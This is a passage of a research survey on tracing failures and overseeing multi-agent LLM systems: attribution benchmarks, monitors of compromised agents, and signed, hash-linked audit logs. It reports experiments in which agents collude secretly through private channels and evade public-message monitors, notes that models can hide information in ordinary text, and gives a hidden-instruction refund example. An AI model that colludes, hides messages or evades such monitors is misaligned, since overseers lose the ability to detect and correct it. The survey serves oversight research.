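| GPT-4o reading the whole record | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Across all 184 runs, EMFA finds the right step about 45% of the time, roughly three times the average of the best method that Zhang and colleagues tried. Much of that improvement came before 2026. GraphTracer, a 2025 method that trains a model specially for the task, found the step in about 39% of the runs, according to the figures Liao and colleagues collected. EMFA's lead over CHIEF is also small, and on the Magentic-One runs it is two runs out of 58.

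EMFA achieved these scores with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. When Liao and colleagues substituted three newer open-weight models, accuracy in identifying the step fell to between 25% and 29% on Magentic-One and to about 40% on the CaptainAgent teams. Newer models therefore don't always do better, but the experiment did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so it doesn't show how well those would do.

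Scores from different tests are hard to compare. *BLADE* (2026) reports finding the right step in 57.6% of cases and the right agent in 66.8%, averaged over five sets of natural and deliberately caused failures. But a judge that simply read the whole record found the right step in 52.0% of cases on the same sets. Most of the difference from the Who&When scores must therefore come from easier runs or a stronger judge.

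A program that checks for simple cues can also match a language model. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested one that only looked for error messages, retries, repetition and drift from the task. On Magentic-One, the program and a GPT-4o judge each found the right step in 17.2% of runs, compared with 12.1% for always blaming the last step. The program named the right agent in 65.5% of runs and the judge in 50.0%. On the CaptainAgent teams, the judge did much better, scoring 30.2% to the program's 12.7%.

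Repairing an agent also requires knowing what kind of mistake it made. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies the mistake before the agent. For each of 14 types of error, such as ignoring the task's requirements, a model decides whether the full record supports the claim that some agent made that error, and names the agent only if it does. This order helps with errors that appear only when several agents' messages are read together, such as two agents working from inconsistent facts.

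Qiao and colleagues tested this on Who&When and on Aegis, a collection of 9,533 runs with automatically inserted errors. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed and incorrect identifications. On the Aegis runs, their best specially trained model scored 60.2 for naming the agent but only 12.2 for naming both the agent and its mistake. On Who&When, no version scored above 7.4 for naming both. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method slightly raised the score for identifying errors, from 11.9 to 13.3, but lowered the score for naming the agent from 55.6 to 43.3.

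Other work aims to attribute failures with less computation. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, describes MASPrism as a lightweight method that uses signals from a model's first pass over the record, before the model writes anything.

### Whether there is one right answer

All these accuracy figures rest on the assumption that each failure has one correct explanation. Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* by having three experts label 289 failed runs independently, without requiring them to agree. Of the steps that at least one expert held responsible, only 16.2% were chosen by all three, and 56.1% were chosen by just one. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code.

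The experts may disagree less than this suggests. They could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of the disagreement could reflect differences in how strict they were. When Chen and colleagues asked experts to name one agent and one step, agreement before discussion was higher for the agent (0.72) than for the step (0.64), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In and colleagues also argue that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse at this task than they are. They had each model examine a run three times and ranked the steps by how often the model blamed them. On a scale from 0 to 1 for matching the experts' ranking, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on automatically assembled teams, against 0.31 for random guessing. On Magentic-One it scored 0.44, against 0.13. The models clearly do better than chance, but at 0.44 many of the experts' choices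 are still ranked wrongly, so the earlier benchmarks cannot fully explain the models' poor results. A ranked list helps an engineer, who can check several suspected steps in turn, more than it helps someone who has to assign blame for a loss.

Researchers can also avoid relying on opinion by causing the failure deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 runs that failed because of an inserted error and would otherwise have succeeded. However, *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have several acceptable answers. They are also simpler than many natural failures, in which several agents make mistakes. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests on 1,750 runs with several agents and leaves out the single-agent runs because methods already solve nearly all of them.

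Investigators can also test counterfactuals by rerunning the system. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step in a failed run, reruns everything after it and checks whether the run now succeeds. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) illustrates the need for such tests with a support agent that reads a customer's message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund and then pays. The payment only carries out the earlier decision, but someone reading through the steps might blame it for the failure.

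In Chen and colleagues' tests, re-running raised accuracy in identifying the step responsible for a failure from 30.3% to 33.3%. Gains may be limited partly because language models can act differently each time, so a single changed outcome may be luck, and investigators would need many repetitions to be confident. They also need a safe copy of the system's surroundings, because they cannot repeat real actions, such as paying a customer, as a test. Neither EMFA's final check nor the human labels in Who&When involved re-running anything, so both depend on a judgement about what would have happened.

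### Incomplete records

Who&When's records contain what each agent produced but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 220 failures that also records each agent's instructions, the messages it could see and the results its tools returned. With the full record and the task's correct answer, their best method that did not use re-running named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3%. With outputs alone, these figures fell to about 54% and 17%. They judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, nobody could reliably identify the cause from the outputs.

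Removing the correct answer to the task also lowered accuracy with the full record, to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. Someone investigating a real failure often has the record but not the answer, because the agents were working on a question whose answer nobody knew.

A record can also lose the agents' names, for instance when someone copies text from a system into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, removed the names from the Who&When records. Accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell from between 35% and 54%, depending on the method, to between 0% and 4%. This is partly because a judge can hardly give the right name when the record no longer contains it. But accuracy in identifying the step where the error occurred, which does not require a name, also fell, in one case from 24.0% to 3.2%.

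Nian and colleagues' remedy is to mark each agent's text by using a secret key to slightly shift its choice of words. An auditor who holds all the keys can later work out which agent wrote which passage. This restored accuracy in identifying the agent that caused the failure to between 21% and 25%. The scheme requires every agent's operator to take part, and heavy rewriting gradually removes the signal. The researchers did not test it against attempts to forge or erase the marks.

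### What changes without an orchestrator

No published work appears to test these attribution methods on peers that coordinate without an orchestrator. Magentic-One has an orchestrator, and CaptainAgent assembles and coordinates its teams. Nian and colleagues did include agents arranged in a chain and identified the author of 83% to 86% of the text, but that experiment did not test whether the method could identify who caused a failure. The closest evidence on partial logs comes from their test with the names removed and Chen and colleagues' test with outputs alone, both on runs that originally had a complete record.

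The definition is harder to apply to peers. Zhang and colleagues assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, so there is always an earliest mistake. On a shared message board, two agents can post at the same moment or act on different versions of the board. There may then be no earliest mistake, and the rule for choosing between two decisive mistakes gives no answer.

Sometimes no single step would be decisive. Suppose the board shows the correct delivery date, but two refund agents each misread it, and the payment tool accepts whichever request arrives first. If one agent were corrected, the other would still pay the refund, so neither mistake is decisive. An orchestrator that gives the job to only one agent prevents this. In a group of peers, investigators would have to test combinations of corrections, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents.

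Chen and colleagues found that removing information about what agents had received reduced accuracy more than removing the description of the system. This suggests that the most useful records on a message board would include which notes each agent had read before it acted, as well as which notes it posted.

An orchestrator also makes some failures easier to find. Chen and colleagues suggest that the orchestrator's mistakes in Magentic-One were relatively easy to spot because it often stepped in visibly, for example to make a new plan after a web search stalled. Early errors were still hard to trace. Their method found the decisive step in only 8% of the Magentic-One runs that went wrong early, compared with 52% of those that went wrong late. Without an orchestrator, agents may have no shared plan to compare their actions with, and if they have several owners, there may be no one who can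 re-run the whole group.

### Tracking responsibility in a simulated network

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) simulated a network without a central view. Its agents were programs that learned by trial and error which actions earned rewards, not language models. They shared resources or worked together in groups of up to 100, with some runs of 500. Up to 10% of them were adversaries that could break the rules and cooperate with each other, and the network could lose or delay messages.

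Alqithami's system records each action and message in a tamper-evident log. It links two events if the earlier one helps to predict the later one, and divides responsibility for each event among the agents using approximate Shapley values. When it detects a harmful pattern, it takes the agents with the largest shares of responsibility and changes their rewards or part of their learned behaviour.

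Alqithami compared this system with a standard learning method without such oversight over 87,480 runs. The share of interactions that broke the rules was lower with the system in 96% of the 324 combinations of settings, with a median reduction of 11.9%. The group's total reward hardly changed, but the effect on inequality between agents was mixed. The system took a median of 71 steps to detect a violation. When 10% of the agents were adversaries, its top suspect was the right agent 97% of the time.

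This is far above any result in the language-model benchmarks, but the task is different. An adversary that keeps breaking a rule leaves many events to learn from, whereas the refund agent made one payment that looked reasonable. Alqithami's rules, such as a limit on inequality, were also precise enough for a program to check. A link between two events means that one predicts the other, which can mislead when a third event causes both. The deployer of a language-model agent usually cannot adjust its rewards while it works, so they would have to change its instructions or permissions instead.

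Alqithami also proves that, under certain conditions, the long-run share of bad interactions stays below 100%. This guarantee is weak because a network in which 99% of interactions broke the rules would satisfy it, so the practical case for the system depends on the simulations.

Acting on a mistaken finding can do more harm than leaving the agents alone. Elina tested Maat, a commercial program that checks each handoff between language-model agents against fixed rules and can stop the work. Maat stopped 94 runs in six simulated workflows, and a later review found that 35 of these stops were false alarms caused by faults in Maat itself. When Elina counted false alarms as failed work, the agents did worse with Maat than without it in four of the six workflows. This result was not in the first version of the paper because that version counted any early stop as a success in three of the workflows.

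### Asking the agents who was responsible

If the record is incomplete, an investigator could ask the agents themselves. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' self-reports in a two-player game, using 400 pairs of agents and data from 764 people who had played the same game. Each player chose one of nine locations. Locations further out offered larger rewards but a higher risk of attack by a predator, and the pair ended up midway between the two choices. After each round, both players stated how much of the credit or blame was their own.

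Like the people, the agents moved towards their partners' choices and claimed slightly more credit for successes than blame for failures. People who cared more about their partner's results showed less of this bias, but the link was weaker among agents and disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. Okada and colleagues conclude that the agents' statements about responsibility were "largely decoupled" from how they compromised and warn against relying on such statements for oversight.

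The statements were still related to what the agents had done. An agent that took more risk than its partner accepted more responsibility, to about the same extent as a person. But this relationship was weaker after an attack than after a success, whereas in people it was stronger after an attack. The agents' statements therefore reflected their actions less well after a loss, which is when an investigator would ask for them. The experiment used only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, with instructions that gave each agent a fixed attitude to risk, so other models may report differently. It also covered shared risks in which both players' choices counted equally, and did not test whether an agent would admit to a mistake it alone had made.

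## Experiments on what can be learned from agents' messages

Agents' own accounts of who was responsible are unreliable, so an overseer may do better to read what the agents wrote to each other while they worked. Reading every message lets someone understand and predict a group only if the messages are recorded, their meaning is clear, and the group's behaviour follows from them. In the refund case, both notes were on the board in plain English, but nobody could have predicted the payment from them without knowing that the refund agent would treat them as an approval. In experiments up to November 2026, groups settled on choices that none of their members favoured alone, and monitors that read only public messages missed most secret collusion.

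### Choices that no agent favours alone

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), later published in *Science Advances*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied agents that exchanged single letters. In groups of 24 agents running on the same model, a program repeatedly picked two agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see only its own last five rounds, and its instructions did not mention a larger group. With all four models tested, the groups still reached a convention of every agent giving the same letter. Groups of 200 also did so.

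The groups favoured some letters even when single agents did not, so testing one agent without a history would not have revealed the bias. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. By their third round, agents chose M 56.3% of the time, and groups went on to settle on M more often than on Q. This happened because agents reacted unevenly to failure. An agent that had tried M and then Q without a match went back to M 85% of the time, but an agent that had tried Q and then M without a match went back to Q only 45% of the time.

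Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always gave the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2%, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. An overseer reading the messages beforehand would have seen every agent in a group giving the same letter, and could not have told from this that some groups' conventions were much easier to overturn than others'.

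Groups can still be predictable despite these results, since the agents' reactions to particular histories already pointed towards M. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that researchers can measure how a language-model agent responds to those around it, which is rarely possible with people. It adds that recent work has used such measurements to predict group behaviour. Predicting individual decisions well may not be enough to predict the group's outcome, so *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) measures errors in both.

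Besides the messages, this kind of prediction requires testing each model in many situations, which is difficult when other owners do not disclose which models they use. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* also cites experiments in which agents follow a majority less strongly as the group grows, so measurements from small groups may be misleading about larger ones.

### Facts that never reach the messages

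A complete message log can still lack important facts if the agents never mention them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested this with 65 tasks in which the facts that all agents share point to the wrong answer. In one task, four agents choose between three places of refuge. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and that a bridge leads there. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The agents have to combine these two facts to see the danger, but nobody tells them that they hold different information.

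Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents given all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Most tasks used groups of four. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. Each of these two sizes had only five to seven tasks.

The agents' errors came mostly from failing to share facts rather than from poor reasoning. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 3.7% of the time. When the researchers automatically added everything each agent knew to its first message, accuracy rose to 92.6%. Weaker groups tended to agree early on the option that the shared facts favoured, so an overseer would have seen an orderly discussion with no sign of missing facts.

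Newer models do much better. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams of four agents running on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol solved 91% of a sample of these tasks, while teams running on Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model, solved 38%. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the agents passed the work along a chain and had practised on 20 similar tasks.

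A fixed procedure also helps. When Li and colleagues had each agent spend two rounds stating one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0%. The procedure benefits an overseer too, because facts that would otherwise have stayed with one agent enter the record before the group decides.

### Monitors that read messages and contacts

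People cannot keep up with the messages of a large group of agents, so researchers have built programs to find agents that an attacker has turned against the others. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that learns only from normal traffic. The monitor converts each agent's message into numbers that represent its meaning and combines them with averages for the agent's contacts and for the whole group. It then ranks agents by how much they differ from the rest.

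BlindGuard rated a compromised agent as more suspicious than a normal one 60% to 94% of the time, depending on the attack and how the agents were connected. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. G-Safeguard, an earlier monitor that learns from labelled attacks, scored about 94% or more on the kinds of attack it was trained on. On a kind it wasn't trained on, it scored 60% to 64%, compared with 73% to 79% for BlindGuard.

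Every test group contained exactly three compromised agents and BlindGuard always flagged three, so these scores do not show how often it would raise a false alarm in a healthy group. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms for both monitors and for their own, AcMAS, which reads activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it writes) instead of messages. They tested agents that worked in fixed rounds and agents that each worked at their own pace, as agents on a message board can.

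| Monitor | Fixed rounds: compromised agents flagged | Fixed rounds: healthy agents flagged | Own pace: compromised agents flagged | Own pace: healthy agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 78–82% | 20–26% | 49–55% | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | 59–63% | 30–35% | 37–42% | 52–56% |
| AcMAS | 93–95% | 4–6% | 92–94% | 5–7% |

When agents worked at their own pace, G-Safeguard flagged healthy agents almost as often as compromised ones, and BlindGuard flagged healthy agents more often than compromised ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the monitors' map of which agents contact each other, which assumes that agents exchange messages synchronously. The results for both monitors varied widely between runs and come from the developers of a competing method. If the results hold up, these monitors would be least reliable in groups where no orchestrator sets the pace.

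AcMAS avoids this problem but needs access to every agent's activations. Companies that offer their models only through an online interface do not normally provide activations. If the agents have several owners, each owner would have to agree to give access.

### Agents that hide what they are doing

Even a complete record may be hard to interpret. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that as agents paraphrase each other, the meanings of their terms can diverge while the conversation still looks consistent to a person. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) point out in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that agents could in principle always fool a monitor that reads only the conversation, because models can hide information in ordinary-looking text.

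In Mohsin and Rahman's main experiment, agents could collude without hidden messages. Committees of three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3-14B, discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options. In 1,000 runs, one or more agents had secret instructions to steer the committee towards the option the evidence did not support. When several agents had these instructions, they also had a private channel that the monitors could not read.

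In 57% of these runs, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. Most of these quiet attempts failed, but they still made up 19% of the successful ones. Mohsin and Rahman set each monitor to raise a false alarm in 1% of the 1,900 runs without collusion, and measured how many attempts it caught before the vote:

| Monitor | What it reads | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Program given every agent's stated position in each round | Public messages | 5% |
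| Language-model judge, same model as the agents | Public messages | 10% |
| Program trained on word frequencies | Public messages | 20% |
| Language-model judge, Mistral-Small-24B | Public messages | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices to join or refuse | Activations | 45% |
| Probe trained on agents with secret instructions | Activations | 86% |

The 5% figure is a ceiling only on what someone can learn from the agents' stated positions. Mohsin and Rahman apply it to everything the public record can reveal, but the other monitors of public messages caught more, perhaps by picking up on wording or tone. The figure also depends on the task, since the same kind of program caught 36% when the agents reviewed computer code.

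Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high when collusion is rare. If 10 out of 10,000 conversations involve collusion, a monitor that catches 25% of them would find two or three and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 40 would be real.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, an April 2026 paper, applied probes (small programs trained to classify activations) to collusion with nearly perfect results, according to Mohsin and Rahman. But all the colluders in that work had instructions to collude and none of the honest agents did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the same instructions and refused. Their version of AcMAS flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. Their own best probe separated the two groups almost perfectly, but did little better than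 chance once they removed the instructions from the input text.

Knowing that an agent has received malicious instructions is still useful, for example after a break-in. But an overseer who used such a probe to assign blame would often accuse agents that had refused to take part. The probe trained on agents' own choices better indicates what they decided, but it misses more than half of the attempts.

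Reading messages works better when agents have no reason to hide. Mohsin and Rahman also tested their probe on conversations from another study in which agents had colluded openly without being told to. The probe did no better than chance, while a program that counted words scored 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What each agent can see along a chain

In hop-by-hop delegation, each agent does the part of a task it can and decides which agent should receive the rest. An agent sees the original task, the work completed so far and the work left to do, but not other agents' memories or any messages that do not pass through it. Because the agents choose the route as they work, an outside observer does not know in advance which agents to watch.

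Laws and colleagues tested what one malicious agent in a team of four could do. Some attacks spoiled the answer, some increased the cost, and others extracted private information from the other agents. The most damaging attacks led to a wrong answer every time the malicious agent received a task that the team would otherwise have solved.

Each agent signs its message and includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that others can detect changes to earlier steps. The receiving agent checks this chain before continuing. An auditor can later check the chain again and give a language model a summary of what each agent received, did and passed on. The auditor therefore sees more of the task than most of the agents did, but not their memories or private instructions.

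Across 13 kinds of attack, the malicious agent was among the suspects in 98% of cases on average. For four of these kinds, the receiving agent detected tampering immediately, but the evidence could only narrow the blame to two agents. A false intermediate result was the hardest attack to trace, and the auditor named the right agent 83% of the time.

The auditor's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. Across seven kinds of attack, an auditor told to look for the agent responsible for a mistake identified the malicious agent 64% of the time. An auditor given a description of what an attacker might want did so 96% of the time. The difference was greatest when one agent extracted another's stored records, an attack that can leave the final answer correct. In these cases, the first auditor identified the malicious agent 14% of the time and the second 100% of the time.

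However, every chain in the test had exactly one malicious agent, and the auditor was set up to name one even if none looked suspicious. It would accuse an agent in every honest chain too, and the 98% figure does not measure such false alarms. Laws and colleagues intend the auditor for cases where the user already suspects a problem. They also assume that malicious agents do not cooperate, so the test does not cover the secret collusion that monitors missed in the committee experiment.

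### Monitors from the same model family

In the chain experiment, the auditor ran on gpt-6.1-sol, the same model as the agents. The results show that a model can often identify a copy of itself that an attacker has turned against the group. An operator might use the same model as a monitor because its most capable model may already be doing the work, and a weaker one might not be able to follow it. An overseer who wants to predict how agents will react to a particular history also needs to test the model they use, since the favoured letters and tipping points in Ashery and colleagues' groups differed between models.

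Monitoring may fail because the monitor makes the same mistakes as the agents. Bisconti and colleagues argue that a supervising model can inherit the biases of the agents it watches, and that several supervisors can fail together if they align with each other's judgements. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks will get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% will, and the second monitor adds nothing.

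Mohsin and Rahman's committee experiment offers limited support for this objection. The judge from the agents' model family caught 10% of attempts, and the judge from another family caught 25%. But the second judge was also a larger model, and the two ranked runs by suspicion equally well across all possible alarm thresholds. A direct test would compare equally capable monitors from both families and count how often they miss the same cases.

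Bisconti and colleagues recommend using different kinds of oversight and separating the supervisors' authority. An operator could follow this advice by running one monitor from each family and investigating whenever either raises an alarm. But if each monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate could reach 2%, doubling the number of false alarms people have to check.

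## Identity and record-keeping systems: designs and tests

Monitors and investigators depend on records that nobody has altered. A company that owns every agent in a group can keep those records itself. When the agents have several owners, each owner keeps a separate log and may have a reason to edit it after something goes wrong. Tests published in 2026 show that cryptography can expose such editing with very little overhead. But a log cannot show events that nobody recorded, and none of the designs tested so far solves that problem.

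### How separate owners can keep one record

A trustworthy record without a central logger combines five things:

1. An identifier that leads to a responsible person or company. Each agent signs with a private key that it keeps secret. A registry lists the identifier next to the matching public key, which others use to check the signature.
2. A signed statement of delegated authority. It sets out what one agent may do on behalf of another, such as the task, the spending limit, the expiry date and whether the agent may pass the job on.
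3. Signed messages. A valid signature shows that whoever held the private key approved exactly this text.
4. A hash-linked log. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, and changing a single character produces a different one. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the link to the next.
5. Copies held by several parties. An owner who controls a whole log could change one entry and recalculate every later hash, but not without being noticed if other parties already hold the old hashes.

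Much of the early research concerned identifiers and authority. Alan Chan and colleagues argued in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running instance of an AI system should have its own identifier. Tobin South and colleagues, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), proposed extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website through another. An agent would carry a credential showing who had authorised it and within what limits.

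### A chain of three agents

Suppose a shop's agent, A, asks agent B to buy kettles. B belongs to a purchasing broker and passes the job to agent C, which belongs to a third company. C then orders £5,000 of kettles, although the shop had set a limit of £3,000. Each handoff produces a receipt that both sides sign:

| Receipt | Signed by | What it states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | B may buy kettles for up to £3,000 by Friday and may pass the job on |
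| 2 | B and C | C may buy kettles for up to £3,000 by Friday; hash of receipt 1 |
| 3 | C and the supplier | C orders kettles for £5,000; hash of receipt 2 |

When the supplier asks the shop for £5,000, an investigator can start from the order and follow the hashes back to A. The receipts prove that C's key signed for a limit of £3,000 and then signed an order for £5,000, and the registry gives the name of C's owner. If someone had changed the limit in receipt 2 after the order, that receipt's hash would no longer match the one in receipt 3. If receipt 2 had said £5,000 from the start, the investigator could compare it with receipt 1 and see that B had passed on more authority than it held. C could have made the same comparison before ordering.

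The receipts do not show why C overspent, because a misread limit, a faulty model and a stolen key would all leave the same signature. A signature also does not make a statement true, so if A had signed for the wrong amount, the receipts would contain that error.

Suppose that, before C placed the order, B wrote in a shared document that the shop had raised the limit to £5,000. Neither company's log covers the document. The three receipts are the same as before, with valid signatures and matching hashes. An investigator would therefore conclude that C had ignored its limit, although B's false message caused the overspending. C's owner could produce a copy of the message, but B didn't sign it, so the investigator couldn't tell whether the owner had invented it.

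The companies could agree in advance that only signed changes of authority count. C's owner would then bear the loss if C acted on an unsigned message, whether or not B sent it. The supplier could also refuse any order above the signed limit, which would prevent the loss. But this rule covers only permissions, not information. If B used the shared document to recommend a supplier that took £3,000 and never delivered, the receipts would all be valid and none would connect the loss to B's advice.

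Dishonest owners can also interfere with the receipts. C might accept the task, refuse to sign and act anyway, so B should withhold the payment details until C has signed. After the loss, B and C could agree to replace receipt 2 with a more convenient version and backdate it. To rule that out, someone outside the two companies must have received the hash of the original before the loss.

### Tests of tamper-evident logs

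*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) builds and tests a log for use in disputes between organisations. For each action, the log records what the agent proposed, which rules and people approved it, what ran and what changed. If another agent delegated the task, the entry also gives that agent's name, the authority it passed on and the hash of the matching entry in its log, which connects the logs of different owners.

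For each group of 100 events, the recorder combines the events' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single 32-byte value, the root, remains. It publishes the root on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain so that no single party can rewrite it. This pairing lets an auditor confirm that an event belongs to the group using about seven other hashes, without seeing the other 99 events.

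Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. They repeated this as they added each layer of protection:

| Type of tampering | Plain log | Hash-linked entries | Plus grouped hashes | Plus publication on a blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% detected | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
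| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Hash-linking alone missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. It also gave no protection when the owner kept two versions of the log to show to different people, because each version was internally consistent. Only a comparison with the published value exposed this. The perfect scores follow almost automatically from the mathematics, so they are not evidence of how well the recorder would do in a real dispute. The test is more useful for showing what each layer adds.

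The overhead was low. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Signing the published value added about 26 milliseconds once every 100 events, and a real system could do this in the background. At the assumed fees, publishing the values for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

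An attacker who takes over the computer can still rewrite any events the recorder has not yet published. At one event per second and 100 events per group, that is up to 100 seconds of history. Publishing every ten events reduces this to ten seconds and raises the lower price to about $23. Anything the attacker writes after the takeover is untrustworthy, however often the recorder publishes.

The structured entries also made the log easier to search. In one simulated failure, the researchers asked which safety check had examined a destructive command. A keyword search of the plain log returned 79 entries, one of them correct, while a search of the structured log returned only the correct one. But a plain log is a weak comparison, and the researchers did not test the recorder against the monitoring tools that companies already use.

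### When a blockchain helps

The blockchain is the most conspicuous part of this design, but it is often unnecessary. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, companies that agree in advance on a neutral party can send their hashes to a timestamping service or a public log, which may be cheaper and simpler. A blockchain is useful when the companies have not agreed on a neutral party. In the kettle example, the shop may never have heard of C's owner before the dispute, and such cases could be common on open networks.

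Even then, the companies need arrangements outside the blockchain to identify which account belongs to which recorder and to store the events themselves, because the blockchain stores only hashes. If C's owner deletes its log, the published value proves that a log existed but not what was in it. B's copy of receipt 2 would survive, but nobody else would have a record of what C did between accepting the job and placing the order.

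The most important weakness is that the log can be incomplete. The recorder captures only actions that pass through it, so an owner who lets an agent act by another route leaves no trace. An owner can also leave an event out of a group before publishing it, and the log will not show that the event is missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the software that handles tool requests inside sealed hardware, which can prove to outsiders that it is running an approved program. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they have not built it, and messages between agents outside the sealed system would still go unrecorded.

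### Recording what each agent received

In the failure-tracing experiments by Chen and colleagues, the information each agent had received was especially useful for finding the faulty step. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) presents a log designed around this kind of information. The log adds a hash-linked entry whenever information moves, for example when an agent reads a web page, shortens its own history, saves something to memory or delegates a task. Each entry lists the sources of the information and how far to trust them. When one agent delegates a task to another, a program can also check that the second agent's permissions do not exceed the first agent's.

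They tested the log on 240 runs, half of which contained an inserted fault of one of six kinds:

| Log | Faulty runs detected | Healthy runs flagged | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tracing format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool requests only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Every movement of information | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Shah and Kathrotia's log identified the faulty step in 98.3% of cases, but in only 48.3% when they removed the links between information and its sources. Each entry took between about 13 and 82 microseconds to write, so the additional detail adds little delay. But they chose faults that matched what the log records, such as an agent exceeding its delegated permissions, and they have not yet tested it on live systems. The 98.3% therefore can't be compared with the scores below 50% that attribution methods achieve on natural failures.

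The design also assumes an honest operator. Shah and Kathrotia do not consider an operator who can rewrite the log, and they leave open what happens if an attacker steers an agent onto an unlogged channel or floods the log with events. Publishing hashes outside the company would address the rewriting but not the other two problems.

They also describe a weakness in signed approvals. When agents retry or delegate a task, they can carry out one approval several times, even with single-use permits, because every retry can obtain a new permit. In the kettle example, C could place two orders for £3,000, both properly signed and both within the limit. To prevent this, someone has to count how often agents have used each approval. The obvious party is the one that granted it, so C would have to check with A before every order, and A would become a central counter for that approval even though the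 group has no central controller.

Neither of these tests involved agents whose owners deceived one another. The closest evidence is the chain experiment by Laws and colleagues, where signed and linked messages sometimes only narrowed the blame to two agents. Countersigned receipts might settle more of these cases, since both sides sign the same text. But nobody appears to have tested them against owners who collude to lie.

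### What Agent2Agent provides

Agents from different companies need a common way to communicate before they can exchange receipts. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes an open standard that lets agents from different vendors find each other, delegate tasks and return results. Google introduced A2A in April 2025. The specification reached version 1.0 in March 2026, which Microsoft (2026) calls its first stable release. In August 2026, the project announced that it was joining the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that also looks after related standards (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026).

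Under A2A, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file describing the agent at a standard web address. *A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, lists what a card must contain: a name, a description, a version, addresses for contacting the agent, its capabilities, the formats it accepts and returns, and its skills. The provider's name is optional, so a card can meet the standard without identifying the company that runs the agent.

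Owners can also sign their cards, but the standard does not require it. A signature shows who signed the card and that nobody has changed it since. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that the reader must still decide which signers to trust. The signature does not prove that the card's description is accurate or cover anything the agent later sends.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is designed to let agents work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. Companies are more likely to connect their agents on these terms because they do not have to reveal how the agents work. However, an investigator who has only the A2A messages would see an agent's reply but not what the agent read or did before sending it.

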